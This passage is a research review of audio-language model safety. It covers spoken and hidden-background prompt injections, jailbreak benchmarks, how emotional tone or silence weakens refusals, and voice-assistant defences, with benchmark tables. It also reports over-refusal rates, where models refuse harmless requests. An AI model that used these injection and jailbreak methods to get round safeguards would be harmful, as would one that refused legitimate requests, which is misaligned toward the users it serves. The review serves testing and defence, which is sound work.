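Gupta and Tanwisuth included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but because of cost they measured refusals on only 28 to 30 requests per model. The finding therefore rests mainly on the open models, which were tested on 850. Another language model labelled the replies, and a human rater who checked 105 replies from the three frontier models agreed with 69% of the labels.

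In the study, system prompts that told models to put higher-ranked instructions first raised the share of replies that visibly did so from 1.3% to 9.1%. But the labelling model had only the replies, so it could not check whether a model had followed the right instruction.

A prompt that tells a model to refuse harmful speech could work the same way, by making the model more likely to refuse any spoken request, harmful or not. The bank's task is easier in one respect, because its rule specifies what the assistant must not say.

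### A spoken question against a typed one

Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, tested five models with and without defensive system prompts. In the experiment closest to a conflict of instructions, the user types a question about a recorded passage from a research abstract, and someone has inserted a second, spoken question into the recording. The typed question might be about the limitations of a kind of software and the spoken one about its strengths. Both questions are harmless, so the models' training to refuse harmful requests doesn't affect the result.

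In the other experiments, the inserted audio contains no instruction to answer something else. It may be a misleading sound, such as a flushing toilet that leads the model to place an office conversation in a bathroom. It may be a sexist generalisation, followed by a typed question about whether the speaker is competent. It may also be a voice claiming that the recording sets the standard for top marks, just before the model rates that recording.

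The table gives results without and then with the defensive prompt. The first two columns show how often the injection failed. The last two show scores, where 1 means the injection made no measurable difference.

| Model | Spoken question | Misleading sound | Biased statement | False standard for sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 3% → 5% | 26% → 28% | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.33 → 0.46 |
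| Qwen-omni-turbo | 92% → 98% | 32% → 30% | 0.43 → 0.62 | 0.04 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% → 32% | 10% → 15% | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.31 → 0.42 |
| SALMONN-7B | 48% → 75% | 64% → 68% | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 94% → 96% | 19% → 21% | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.81 → 0.88 |

Without a defensive prompt, the spoken question succeeded in 97% of trials with GPT-4o and 90% with Qwen2-Audio. This is the strongest sign in these studies that a spoken instruction can override a written one. Qwen2-Audio acted on instructions in a recording even though it had followed the transcript in most of Billa's factual conflicts.

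Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the inserted question should have no authority by default, because it is part of the audio that the user supplied for the model to work on. But the input to GPT-4o was somewhat ambiguous, since people normally speak their questions to a voice assistant and nothing marked this one as somebody else's.

The defensive prompt did not clear up the confusion either, because it did not identify the typed instruction as the user's. It instructed the model to put the user's original instruction first and ignore conflicting instructions in background or overlapping speech. If the model detected several instructions in the audio, it was to follow whichever seemed most coherent and relevant as the user's main request. A model that treated the spoken question as the user's could therefore follow the prompt and still fail the test. The prompt "answer only the typed question" might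 have worked much better.

Even so, the prompt improved SALMONN's result by 27 percentage points and Qwen2-Audio's by 22. The other three models gained 2 to 6 points. Two of them already resisted more than 90% of the injections, so they had little room to improve, but GPT-4o had plenty. Hou and colleagues say they drew 100 of about 10,000 question-and-answer pairs per task for judging. If the percentages are based on those 100 pairs, GPT-4o's gain is two replies and could easily be chance.

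Some of the resistance to spoken instructions may come from a lack of ability. The models that followed written instructions best tended to resist spoken ones least, which makes sense if weaker models often fail to notice or carry out the inserted question. With only five models, this is only weak evidence. Models that refused harmful text more often also tended to resist better.

The scores for false standards have the same weakness. Hou and colleagues calculate them as

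$$\text{JRI} = 1 - \frac{|\mu_w - \mu_{wo}|}{\max(|\mu_N - \mu_{wo}|,\ 0.01)} \times (1 - p)$$

where $\mu_w$ and $\mu_{wo}$ are the model's average ratings of poor recordings with and without the injection, $\mu_N$ is its average rating of good recordings, and $p$ is the corrected p-value for the change. Suppose that a model normally gives poor recordings 1 out of 5 and good ones 5, and that the injection raises the poor ones to 3. With $p$ close to zero, its score is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. But a model that gave every recording a 3, whatever it heard, would score a perfect 1. SALMONN's 0.99 might reflect good judgement or no judgement at all.

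Each of the four experiments used a defensive prompt written for its own kind of injection, so an operator would need to combine the four prompts or know in advance which attack to expect. With its tailored prompt, Qwen-omni-turbo's score for judging emotions got slightly worse, falling from 0.56 to 0.53.

The experiment did not test a typed version of the inserted question. The nearest comparison is with Zhang and colleagues' study, in which GPT-4o scored 62.5 when an instruction appeared in tool output, far above the 3% for speech. The difference may not be due to the audio, because the two studies used different versions of GPT-4o, different tasks and different scoring, and tool output arrives in a channel marked as separate from the user's. GPT-4o mini scored zero against the typed injections, so a score as low as 3% is possible with text alone.

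### Defence prompts across twelve models

In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three defence prompts on a wider range of models. They gave 12 audio-language models 246 harmful requests, both in plain speech and under eight kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Its labels closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 180 answers.

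All three prompts came from work on models that process images, and Peng and colleagues replaced words such as "image" with "audio". The JailbreakBench prompt is a general instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The FigStep prompt instructs the model to check for harmful written instructions and decline to assist with them. The AdaShield prompt instructs it to examine the input for signs of harmful activity, consider the input together with the instruction, and answer "I am sorry" if it finds any. The replacement left two of the prompts oddly worded, because they now instruct the model to look for text in the audio.

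| Defence prompt | Attack success, plain spoken requests | Attack success, average with jailbreaks | Extra attempts needed when an attack still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 53.7% | – |
| JailbreakBench | 11.9% | 43.7% | 16.0% |
| FigStep | 9.2% | 40.5% | 31.6% |
| AdaShield | 9.4% | 34.1% | 63.8% |

Each prompt cut harmful answers to plain requests by almost half or more, so written prompts clearly have some influence over responses to speech. They were less effective against the full set of attacks, and about a third of attempts still succeeded with the best prompt. The last column covers only attacks that make repeated attempts, which a prompt may slow even if it doesn't stop them.

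Peng and colleagues could not add the defence to the system prompt of five of the twelve models (DiVA, Gemini 2.0 Flash, LLaMA-Omni, SALMONN and Spirit LM), so they put it in the user's message. For these models, the experiment shows whether a written warning from the user affects the response to speech from the same user. The hierarchy gives both the same rank, so it does not determine which should prevail. The averages combine these five models with the other seven, so they cannot show whether the system position gave the defence any extra weight.

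The prompts' effect on harmless requests is also uncertain. AdaShield, which prevented the most attacks, lowered accuracy on 455 spoken multiple-choice questions by as much as 6.3%. For this test, the researchers added the defence to the written user instruction for every model, including the seven that had a system prompt in the safety test, so the setup for those seven differed between the tests. General-knowledge questions also give an overcautious model little reason to refuse. A better test would use harmless requests that sound alarming, as XSTest does in text. Without such a test, it is unclear whether some of AdaShield's advantage comes from the general readiness to refuse that Gupta and Tanwisuth found.

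Peng and colleagues compared typed and spoken requests without a defence and found an average attack success rate of 17.0% in text and 21.5% in speech. Two models account for the entire increase. LLaMA-Omni's rate rose from 9.6% to 58.9% and VITA-1.0's from 12.6% to 41.5%. The average for the other ten was slightly lower in speech, at 15.8% compared with 18.2%, partly because SpeechGPT and Spirit LM process speech poorly. These individual results are more useful than the overall average to an operator choosing a model.

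### A hidden request under an ordinary one

VoxSafeBench reports the most alarming percentages on audio injection, but they are easy to misread. In one task, Wang and colleagues gave models 552 English and Chinese recordings with a harmless request in the foreground and an unsafe one in the background. For example, a caller might ask about the weather while another voice asks how to pick a lock. The model should answer the harmless request and ignore or refuse the unsafe one.

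The headline measure is overlap-induced conversion, which ranges from 46.8% to 81.6% across the eight model variants. It isn't the share of recordings that produced an unsafe reply. To calculate it, the researchers first collect the unsafe replies, then give the model each hidden request on its own. The measure is the share of those unsafe replies for which the model handles the hidden request safely when it comes alone:

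$$\text{OIC} = \frac{\text{unsafe replies whose hidden request is handled safely alone}}{\text{all unsafe replies}}$$

The counts below follow from the published percentages if half of the recordings are in each language.

| Model | Unsafe replies, out of 552 | Of these, handled safely alone | OIC | Conversions as a share of all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 38 | 31 | 81.6% | 5.6% |
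| Mimo-Audio | 76 | 46 | 60.5% | 8.3% |
| Mimo-Audio, thinking | 77 | 36 | 46.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 57 | 41 | 71.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 27 | 21 | 77.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 42 | 28 | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 36 | 27 | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 50 | 31 | 62.0% | 5.6% |

Kimi-Audio has the highest conversion share, 81.6%, but one of the lower numbers of unsafe replies. Hiding the request turned a safe response into an unsafe one in 5.6% of its recordings. This is still a weakness, because an attacker who can try many recordings needs only a few to work.

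A model that otherwise behaves well is also likely to have a high conversion share. If a model safely handles 95% of the hidden requests when they come alone, and overlap makes it fail on a random few, about 95% of its unsafe replies will be conversions. The thinking version of Mimo-Audio has the lowest share partly because it mishandled 41 of its 77 requests even without the overlap, so its low share is not a sign of safety.

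The measure also counts only requests that a model answered safely alone but unsafely when hidden, and leaves out those it would have answered harmfully alone but ignored when hidden. Determining whether overlap makes a model more dangerous on balance would require the unsafe rate for all 552 hidden requests when asked alone.

Here too, a model can look safe because it misheard the hidden request, and Wang and colleagues did not directly test whether the models could understand these requests. On separate recordings with people talking in the background, Kimi-Audio detected the background speech 35% of the time and Gemini-3-Pro 91.5%, so part of Kimi-Audio's good result may be due to poor hearing.

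The hidden voice did not contradict the system prompt in this task. The prompt listed the speaker's identity, the way they spoke and what was happening in the background, including other speakers, as possible sources of relevant information, but it did not specify whom to obey. This wording might have drawn the models' attention to the hidden voice. An instruction to take requests only from the main speaker might have reduced the unsafe replies. The prompt's effect is unknown because the researchers did not run the task without it.

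Wang and colleagues also tested whether models reveal a secret to an impostor who openly asks for it. In real recordings, one speaker shares a secret with the model, and either that speaker or an impostor later asks for it. Gemini-3-Pro withheld the secret from English-speaking impostors 64% of the time and from Chinese-speaking ones 50% of the time. GPT-4o-Audio and the standard Qwen3-Omni withheld it from impostors only about 10% of the time in either language. These models do not reliably treat a new voice as a different person with different rights, even with a system prompt reminding them to consider who is speaking.

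For the bank, a change of speaker matters more than hidden speech. A rule such as "discuss the account only with the account holder" depends on the assistant keeping track of who is talking, and a caller needs no technical skill to hand the phone to somebody else. It is safer to have separate software check identity and withhold the account data until then.

### An experiment that would isolate speech

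No published experiment appears to hold the system prompt fixed and change only whether the request is typed or spoken. JALMBench comes closest, but it doesn't report a figure for typed requests with a defence prompt. FigStep's defence prompt lowered the attack success rate for spoken requests by about 12 percentage points. To have a larger effect on typed requests, it would have to lower their rate from 17.0% to below about 5%.

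A complete experiment would test the same model under six conditions, giving it each request in three forms (typed, spoken, and as an automatic transcript of the recording), both with and without the bank's system prompt. The transcript shows how much of any difference comes from transcription errors. All three forms should appear in the same place in the user's turn, because the order of audio and text can change which one a model follows.

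Tests should use requests that only the system prompt forbids, such as reading out an account number, so that a refusal can be attributed to the prompt rather than to the model's training.

Suppose the tester counts a breach whenever the assistant reads out the number, and gets these results. All figures in this example are invented.

| Form of the request | Breaches, prompt off | Breaches, prompt on | Prevented by the prompt |
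|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Transcribed | 41% | 12% | 29 points |
| Spoken | 44% | 22% | 22 points |

If $b$ is the breach rate, the amount by which the prompt does less work in speech is

$$(b_{\text{typed, off}} - b_{\text{typed, on}}) - (b_{\text{spoken, off}} - b_{\text{spoken, on}}) = 30 - 22 = 8 \text{ points}$$

With the system prompt on, breaches are 12 points more common in speech than in text. The gap was already 4 points without the prompt, so the prompt-on results alone overstate the problem. The transcript accounts for 1 of the remaining 8 points, and the other 7 depend on the model receiving sound instead of words.

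In the table, the prompt stops three quarters of typed breaches and half of spoken ones, so it is weaker in speech whether the reduction is measured as a proportion or in percentage points. Percentage points alone can mislead when the starting rates are far apart. If spoken breaches had fallen from 20% to 5%, the drop would have been 15 points, half the drop in text, even though the prompt would have stopped three quarters of the breaches in both forms.

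Testers must exclude misheard requests before calculating any of these figures. Suppose the table leaves out 20 of 200 spoken requests that the model misheard, and that it never read out a number in those cases. Including them would lower the spoken breach rates to 39.6% and 19.8%. The prompt would then seem to reduce the breach rate by 19.8 points instead of 22, and its apparent weakness in speech would grow from 8 points to 10.2. Testers can avoid this by asking the model to repeat each request in a separate session without the bank's rule, then keeping only the requests it understood in all three forms.

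The experiment would also need many requests. With 200 per condition, and treating the conditions as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the 8-point difference is about 12 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 per condition, the margin falls to about 4 points. Using the same requests in every condition should reduce it further. Testing several voices and several wordings of the rule would guard against a result that depends on one voice or wording.

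The test should also include harmless requests, for the reason Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest. Suppose that with the prompt on, the assistant refuses 90% of forbidden requests and 5% of permitted ones in text, but 78% and 2% in speech. Then $d'$ is about 2.9 in text and 2.8 in speech, while $c$ rises from about 0.2 to 0.6. The assistant would be nearly as good at telling forbidden requests from permitted ones in speech, but less ready to refuse. A firmer prompt might be enough to fix that, whereas a large fall in $d'$ would mean that the assistant had become worse at recognizing which requests the rule covers.

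The same design can test audio injection if the caller plays a voicemail containing the forbidden request and the written version is a pasted transcript of that voicemail. The transcript should have no more labeling than the recording. If the transcript is in quotation marks under the heading "Voicemail" but the recording plays without an introduction, the model may resist the written request better only because it was labeled.

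## How tone and background sound loosen refusals

A caller can ask for an account number calmly, angrily or with a television on in the background. If sound alone can make an assistant less likely to refuse, it may refuse one of these requests and grant another, even though the transcripts are identical. Comparing recordings of the same words also isolates the effect of sound better than comparing speech with text, because switching between speech and text changes the whole form of the input.

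In most models tested, the speaker's emotion changes the share of harmful answers by only a few percentage points, and the emotion that produces the highest share varies by model. Playing irrelevant sound alongside typed requests had a much larger effect on at least one older model, Qwen-Audio.

### One request in six voices

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of emotion. A speech synthesiser read the 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. Each emotion came in low, medium and high intensity, modelled on CREMA-D, a collection of acted recordings, while the speaker's other characteristics stayed the same. This produced one neutral clip and fifteen emotional ones per request, or 8,320 in total.

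At least three people listened to each clip. If they disagreed about an emotional clip's emotion or intensity, the researchers synthesised it again.

The researchers gave ten models the clips, each with a written prompt to respond to the speech. They also gave the models the original requests as text. They scored the answers in two ways. The non-refusal rate is the share of answers that contain no stock refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". The unsafe rate, equivalent to an attack success rate, is the share that GPT-4o judged both to follow the request and to provide harmful information.

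All figures in the table are percentages. The spoken figures are averages over all six voices, and the last column covers only the five emotions.

| Model | Non-refusal, typed → spoken | Unsafe, typed → spoken | Unsafe, neutral voice | Unsafe, lowest to highest emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.96 → 4.98 | 2.31 → 1.84 | 1.54 | 1.15 to 2.76 (sad) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.92 → 0.48 | 0.96 → 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.38 (sad) |
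| DeSTA2.5 | 2.69 → 2.92 | 2.88 → 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.38 to 1.03 (fearful) |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.81 → 86.95 | 23.65 → 28.12 | 34.23 | 21.73 to 32.18 (happy) |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.38 → 75.19 | 48.46 → 73.55 | 72.88 | 70.77 to 81.03 (disgusted) |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.35 → 79.59 | 45.19 → 68.21 | 64.04 | 67.50 to 71.79 (angry) |
| SpeechGPT | 8.85 → 29.61 | 19.04 → 15.06 | 17.50 | 12.82 to 16.35 (sad) |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.15 → 10.13 | 1.15 → 4.88 | 3.27 | 3.14 to 8.01 (angry) |
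| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.88 → 4.11 | 2.12 → 2.61 | 1.73 | 1.99 to 3.14 (disgusted, happy) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.92 → 9.94 | 1.35 → 3.39 | 3.08 | 2.76 to 4.81 (disgusted) |

### SALMONN 7B's rise of 67.14

SALMONN 7B has by far the largest change in the table. Feng and colleagues report that its non-refusal rate rose by "67.14%" from text to speech, meaning 67.14 percentage points, from 19.81% to 86.95%. Answers without a refusal phrase became more than four times as common.

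Emotion accounts for little of the rise. The neutral voice alone raised the rate to 82.69%, accounting for 62.88 of the 67.14 points. Some of that increase may not be due to speech either, because the typed requests apparently lacked the written prompt that accompanied the recordings.

The unsafe rate rose by only 4.47 points because an answer can lack a refusal phrase and still be harmless. At least 59% of SALMONN 7B's answers to spoken requests were neither refusals nor harmful. This fits the irrelevant answers Yang and colleagues had already seen from this model.

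Counting refusal phrases can also make a model look safer than it is. SALMONN 7B's unsafe rate for typed requests was higher than its non-refusal rate, so unless the judge was wrong, some answers contained both a refusal phrase and harmful information. The unsafe rate is therefore the better measure of harmful output.

The two measures rank the voices differently. Anger and fear gave SALMONN 7B its highest non-refusal rates, 91.28% and 89.61%, but its lowest unsafe rates, 22.31% and 21.73%. The neutral voice had the lowest non-refusal rate and the highest unsafe rate. The non-refusal rate alone is therefore a misleading measure of how anger affects this model's safety, because angry speakers got harmful help less often than neutral ones.

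### What emotion adds to a neutral voice

Comparing each model's unsafe rate for the neutral voice with its average for the five emotional voices gives the clearest measure of emotion's effect. Emotion raised the rate in eight of the ten models, but in six of those by only about one percentage point or less. The rate rose more in Typhoon-audio, from 64.0% to 69.0%, and in MiniCPM-o-2.6, from 3.3% to 5.2%. It fell in SpeechGPT, from 17.5% to 14.6%, and in SALMONN 7B, from 34.2% to 26.9%.

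Feng and colleagues stress the spread between emotions, which they call a sign of unstable safety training. Including the neutral voice, the spread is large in both SALMONN models, at 12.50 points for the smaller and 10.26 for the larger. Some of the other differences depend on very few answers. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni gave between two and six harmful answers to the 1,560 clips in each emotion, which is too few to conclude that it is most vulnerable to sad voices.

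MiniCPM-o-2.6 is the best example of emotion loosening a refusal. Its unsafe rate was 16.92% for strong anger, 3.65% for medium anger and 3.46% for mild anger. Confusion seems to play a part even here, because most of the additional answers without a refusal phrase were not harmful. Between the neutral and angry voices, the non-refusal rate rose by 18.5 points, but the unsafe rate rose by only 4.7.

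Feng and colleagues also conclude that medium intensity is often the most dangerous. They tested this only with the emotion that gave each model its highest unsafe rate, and medium intensity was worst in five of the ten models. In DeSTA2.5, it was worse than low intensity by a single clip. High intensity was worst in two models, and intensity made no difference in Qwen2.5-Omni. In both SALMONN models, medium intensity was the safest of the three. This evidence gives an operator little reason to treat moderate emotion as a special danger.

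All ten models are now old. In VoxSafeBench, varying the voice, including its emotion, made little difference to newer models' refusals of plain harmful requests. Emotion still affects whether models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measured these over-refusals while keeping the words and background the same. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of requests in a neutral voice, 45.5% in a fearful one and 44.5% in a happy one. Gemini-2.5 refused slightly more when the voice was emotional, going from 65.8% in a neutral voice to 67.3% in a fearful one and 68.5% in a happy one.

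Switching from a male to a female voice lowered Qwen3-Omni's over-refusal rate from 49.8% to 41.8%, a larger effect than changing the speaker's emotion had. Emotion may therefore be just one of many vocal changes that affect whether the model refuses borderline requests.

Speaking style can also affect jailbreaks. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Now You Hear Me* that reading an existing jailbreak aloud in a persuasive or emotional style made it more successful than the typed version in two models but less successful in a third.

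### A typed question with irrelevant sound

In all of these tests, the model had to understand the speech before it could refuse. Yang and colleagues removed that requirement in another part of their 2024 study. They typed the harmful question in full and added a short clip of silence or random noise. Because the clip contained no words, any change in the answer came from how sound affects the model's handling of text, an effect this test isolates better than the others.

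The tests with random noise and silence covered Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and the two SALMONN models, using the same 350 questions and five attempts per question as before. Random noise affected all four models. Silence affected the two Qwen models but made little difference to the SALMONN models.

The largest change was in Qwen-Audio, where the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer differed from the text-only result by up to 32.58%. Yang and colleagues use percentages to mean percentage points elsewhere in their paper. If they do so here, adding a meaningless clip raised the share from 19.71% to about 52%, since 19.71% could not fall by 32.58 points.

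That result is the worst case among many clips of different lengths and kinds, so it overstates the typical effect. Counting by question also makes a modest change per attempt look larger. Still, silence contains no request or tone of voice that could explain the change.

*When Silence Matters* (2025) uses a similar design on harmless reasoning problems. It pairs each written problem with silence, noise or environmental sounds and measures how much accuracy drops and how often answers change. If irrelevant sound also disrupts reasoning, the weaker refusals may be part of a general disruption rather than a specific failure of safety training.

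Added speech can have an effect even when its words are harmless. In *Acoustic Interference*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that adding harmless speech to a typed jailbreak made weak jailbreaks more successful and strong ones less successful. Part of this pattern would appear even without added speech whenever researchers sort requests by their first results and test them again.

### Emotional users and written policies

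None of these experiments gave the model a rule that appeared only in the operator's system prompt, so they don't show whether an upset caller is more likely to get the bank's assistant to break its account-number rule.

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi et al., 2026) tested agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 580 customer-service tasks in ten fields such as airlines, banking and telecoms. Each agent's system prompt contained the company's policy. The airline policy, for instance, requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Another language model played the customer, with one of 22 emotions and set levels of politeness, urgency and trust.

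These customers typed. The benchmark contains no audio, so it can show only whether emotional wording affects obedience to a written policy.

Policy violations were common. Even among the stronger models, the violation rate reached about 67% for some emotions in telehealth and 91% in telecoms. Singh and colleagues mostly describe these violations as unconfirmed or unnecessary actions, which an agent can take without pressure from the customer.

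The high rates don't show that emotion caused the violations. Singh and colleagues wrote an emotion-free version of every task but didn't report scores for these versions in their main results. The emotions are also hard to compare because the researchers chose each task's emotion to suit its story, so angry customers and relieved ones wanted different things. In a separate analysis of failed conversations, policy and interaction faults made up 4% to 10% of all faults in each field. Errors such as misreading the customer's intent or taking steps in the wrong order were much more common.

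The closest spoken test is the benchmark *VAmoS Part Deux* by Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in which an AI caller with a calm or angry manner phones a utility company's billing line and makes two to four requests. The fourteen systems answering the calls include end-to-end models and cascades. Their system prompt tells them to verify the caller before discussing the account, and they complied in 99.0% of the calls that received a verdict.

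This is encouraging for the bank, but the system prompt was only partly responsible. The software also withheld account records until the caller passed verification, so even an agent that gave in to an impatient caller had nothing to read out. Meyer and colleagues don't give separate figures on this restriction for calm and angry callers. Agents completed 30.4% of angry calls and 27.8% of calm ones, but the two groups had different tasks, so the researchers rightly decline to attribute the higher rate to anger.

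It is therefore still unclear whether emotion makes models follow a written policy less closely, for either typed or spoken requests. Running the emotion-free tasks in τ-Emotion-Bench would largely answer this for text. For speech, researchers would need to give calm and angry callers the same tasks.

### Mishearing, social influence or shifted activations

Mishearing is the easiest explanation to test. It could explain much of the emotion results, but it cannot explain Yang and colleagues' silence and noise results, because the model received the whole question in writing. Feng and colleagues had people check that the emotion clips matched the requests, but did not check whether the models understood them. A model that mishears an angry speaker will tend to give more answers that are neither refusals nor harmful, as SALMONN 7B did. Mishearing is a poor explanation for an increase in harmful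 answers, like MiniCPM-o-2.6's, because a model has to understand a request to give a harmful answer to it.

Background speech causes a different kind of mishearing, in which the agent confuses the caller with someone else. In Meyer and colleagues' test, a television cut the share of completed calls from 38.7% to 8.6%, while street noise did not reduce it. Some agents answered the broadcast or broke off their own replies. *τ-Voice* (2026) found a smaller drop, from 31–51% of tasks completed in clean audio to 26–38% with noise, accents and realistic turn-taking. Both benchmarks measure task completion, and neither shows that the confusion made agents more likely to do something forbidden. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) attributes most of the leading systems' errors to a failure to act correctly on cues they had heard.

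Yu and colleagues favour a social explanation, in which models have picked up human social habits in training and are more likely to comply with a speaker who sounds confident or sympathetic. Their main comparison is between the typed jailbreak and whichever of five speaking styles worked best, so it can't confirm this explanation. The spoken version could do better because of the style, because of speech in general, or because it had five chances.

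Research on text models gives this explanation mixed support. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a first-person statement of feeling to 512 requests and left the rest of each request unchanged. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless requests from 17.19% to 21.35%, and Qwen3-8B's also rose. Refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent shift. If audio-language models had simply inherited this response to emotion, they should refuse more harmless requests from emotional callers, as Gemini-2.5 did but Qwen3-Omni did not. *EmoRSS* also cites earlier studies in which stressful or persuasive wording made text models more compliant, so the effect may depend on what the emotion suggests about the request.

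Yang and colleagues propose that irrelevant sound shifts the model's internal representation of the question to a region where its safety training is unreliable. When they plotted the models' activations in two dimensions, adding a clip usually moved the questions to a new place. In SALMONN-7B, where silence barely affected safety, longer silences moved them only gradually.

This is suggestive, but they represented each question by the average activation over the whole input. If that average includes the audio positions, adding a clip would change it even if the model processed the text exactly as before. The drift-correction experiments by Guo and colleagues are better evidence because undoing a shift in activations restored many refusals.

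Miao and colleagues tried something similar for emotional text. They estimated how emotion had shifted the activations related to refusal, then reversed that shift. Refusals of harmless requests in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 21.35% to 18.75%. A shift in a random direction lowered them almost as much, to 19.53%, but it also made the model comply with 7.71% of harmful requests, while the targeted change kept compliance at zero. The result supports the idea that emotion moves the model's activations along features tied to refusal, but the evidence that this movement caused the extra refusals is weak.

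Shifted activations and social influence are compatible explanations. A persuasive voice could influence a model only by changing its activations, so a shift doesn't show whether the model responded to the emotion or to an unfamiliar sound. Silence and noise also changed refusals, so social meaning isn't necessary for the effect, but it may still contribute when a person speaks.

To separate the effects of mishearing, social influence and unusual sound, testers would need to give the model the same request in an angry voice, in a neutral voice with a written note that the caller is angry, and in a neutral voice over wordless noise. Keeping only the requests that the model can repeat correctly in every version would remove most of the mishearing. If the note loosened refusals about as much as the angry voice did, social influence would be the better explanation. If the noise had that effect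 and the note did not, the anger would probably matter only as an unusual sound.

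## Defences beyond the system prompt and what they cost

An operator who doesn't want to rely on the system prompt can put a filter in front of the model, change the model's activations while it answers, train it on spoken examples, or replace it with a cascade. Each approach has reduced harmful answers in at least one published test. These defences usually also make the model refuse more harmless requests, but this doesn't show up in some tests because their harmless requests are too easy.

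### Filters that read a transcript and filters that process sound

The simplest filter transcribes the caller's speech and runs a text classifier on the transcript. It works in front of any model and lets the operator reuse existing text moderation tools. If the transcript is accurate, the filter should catch a spoken request for help with a bomb as reliably as a typed one. It can't catch a danger that is only in the sound, such as a scream or a cloned voice.

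*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) keeps the transcript filter and adds a second filter that scores the waveform for features such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or the sound of someone handling a weapon. A final step combines both filters' scores under rules that depend on the product. For example, a platform may allow children's voices and adults' sexual remarks but block sexual content in a child's voice. The bank could write a similar rule for a balance request with a second voice in the room, but it would need a detector for that second voice.

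Kang and colleagues report 15% higher accuracy than Gemini 3 acting as the judge, with nearly half the delay. Accuracy counts missed harm and false alarms together, so the figure doesn't show which improved. Their test collection also can't show how much a transcript filter would miss in ordinary use, because they kept an unsafe recording only if standard transcript moderation had failed to flag it.

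A general guard of either kind wouldn't enforce the bank's account-number rule. The bank would have to write that rule into the transcript filter or check each reply for the number.

### SALMONN-Guard's two figures

*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single guard model trained to judge speech, other sounds and text together. Despite its name, SALMONN-Guard is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, fine-tuned on about 10,000 recordings, 82% of them harmful. It can either label a recording as harmful or harmless, or refuse harmful requests itself and pass harmless ones on to the main model.

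They tested it on SACRED-Bench, which has 2,481 harmful recordings of three kinds and 400 harmless ones. The table gives attack success rates, except in the last row.

| Recording | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | SALMONN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech overlapping harmless speech | 37.25% | 99.78% | 12.93% |
| Harmful sounds behind harmless speech | 88.56% | 100% | 5.16% |
| Harmful dialogue between several speakers | 63.93% | 87.02% | 14.08% |
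| All harmful recordings | 66.75% | 92.83% | 11.32% |
| Harmless recordings wrongly flagged | 1.00% | 1.25% | 0% |

The abstract of the February 2026 version reports a reduction from 66% to 20%, but the results section reports a reduction to 11.32%. The lower figure matches the weighted average of the three kinds of recording, so the 20% is probably left over from an earlier draft.

The researchers tested the guard and Gemini separately, so neither figure is a reduction in Gemini's own failures. The comparison with Qwen2.5-Omni, whose rate fell from 92.83% to 11.32%, shows the effect of the training more clearly. If the guard screened inputs to Gemini, it should let through no more than the 11.32% it missed, and Gemini might refuse some of those.

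"Attack success" also has an unusual meaning for the first two kinds of recording. The researchers asked questions such as whether the recording was suitable for a young child, and counted the attack as successful if the model answered yes. This measures whether the model recognises harmful material. Only the dialogues test whether it gives harmful help. They are paired with a typed question that seems harmless on its own.

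The recordings with harmful sounds are the best evidence for needing a guard that processes audio. Their transcripts contain only harmless speech, so a text filter on the transcript cannot detect the harm.

The guard's attack success rates were also low on two kinds of attack missing from its training data, at 0% and 3%, compared with 23.17% and 33% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

The 0% false-alarm rate is less impressive. None of the nine other models flagged more than 4.75% of the harmless recordings, which suggests they were easy to recognise. These recordings were also controls only for the overlapping speech and the background sounds. A guard that refused every question about a conversation between several people would have had the same false-alarm rate, but it would wrongly refuse a couple who called the bank together.

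### How SARSteer adds a refusal signal

With an open-weight model, an operator can also intervene while the model is answering. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector to the model's activations that makes refusal more likely, without retraining the model.

Lin and colleagues first tried a vector computed from speech, the average activation for harmless requests minus the average for harmful ones. Adding it raised Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate on their main test from 51.6% to 84.0%, and they concluded that speech activations are unsuitable for this kind of steering. A simpler explanation, suggested by Foo and Lee's experiment, is that the vector moves a harmful request towards the harmless ones, which the model answers. Foo and Lee subtracted in the opposite order, and adding their vector made Qwen2.5-Omni more likely to refuse.

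A second spoken vector should have encouraged refusal, because it was the average for harmful requests that the model refused minus the average for those it answered. Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate instead rose to 90.8%, which is harder to explain away than the first vector's result.

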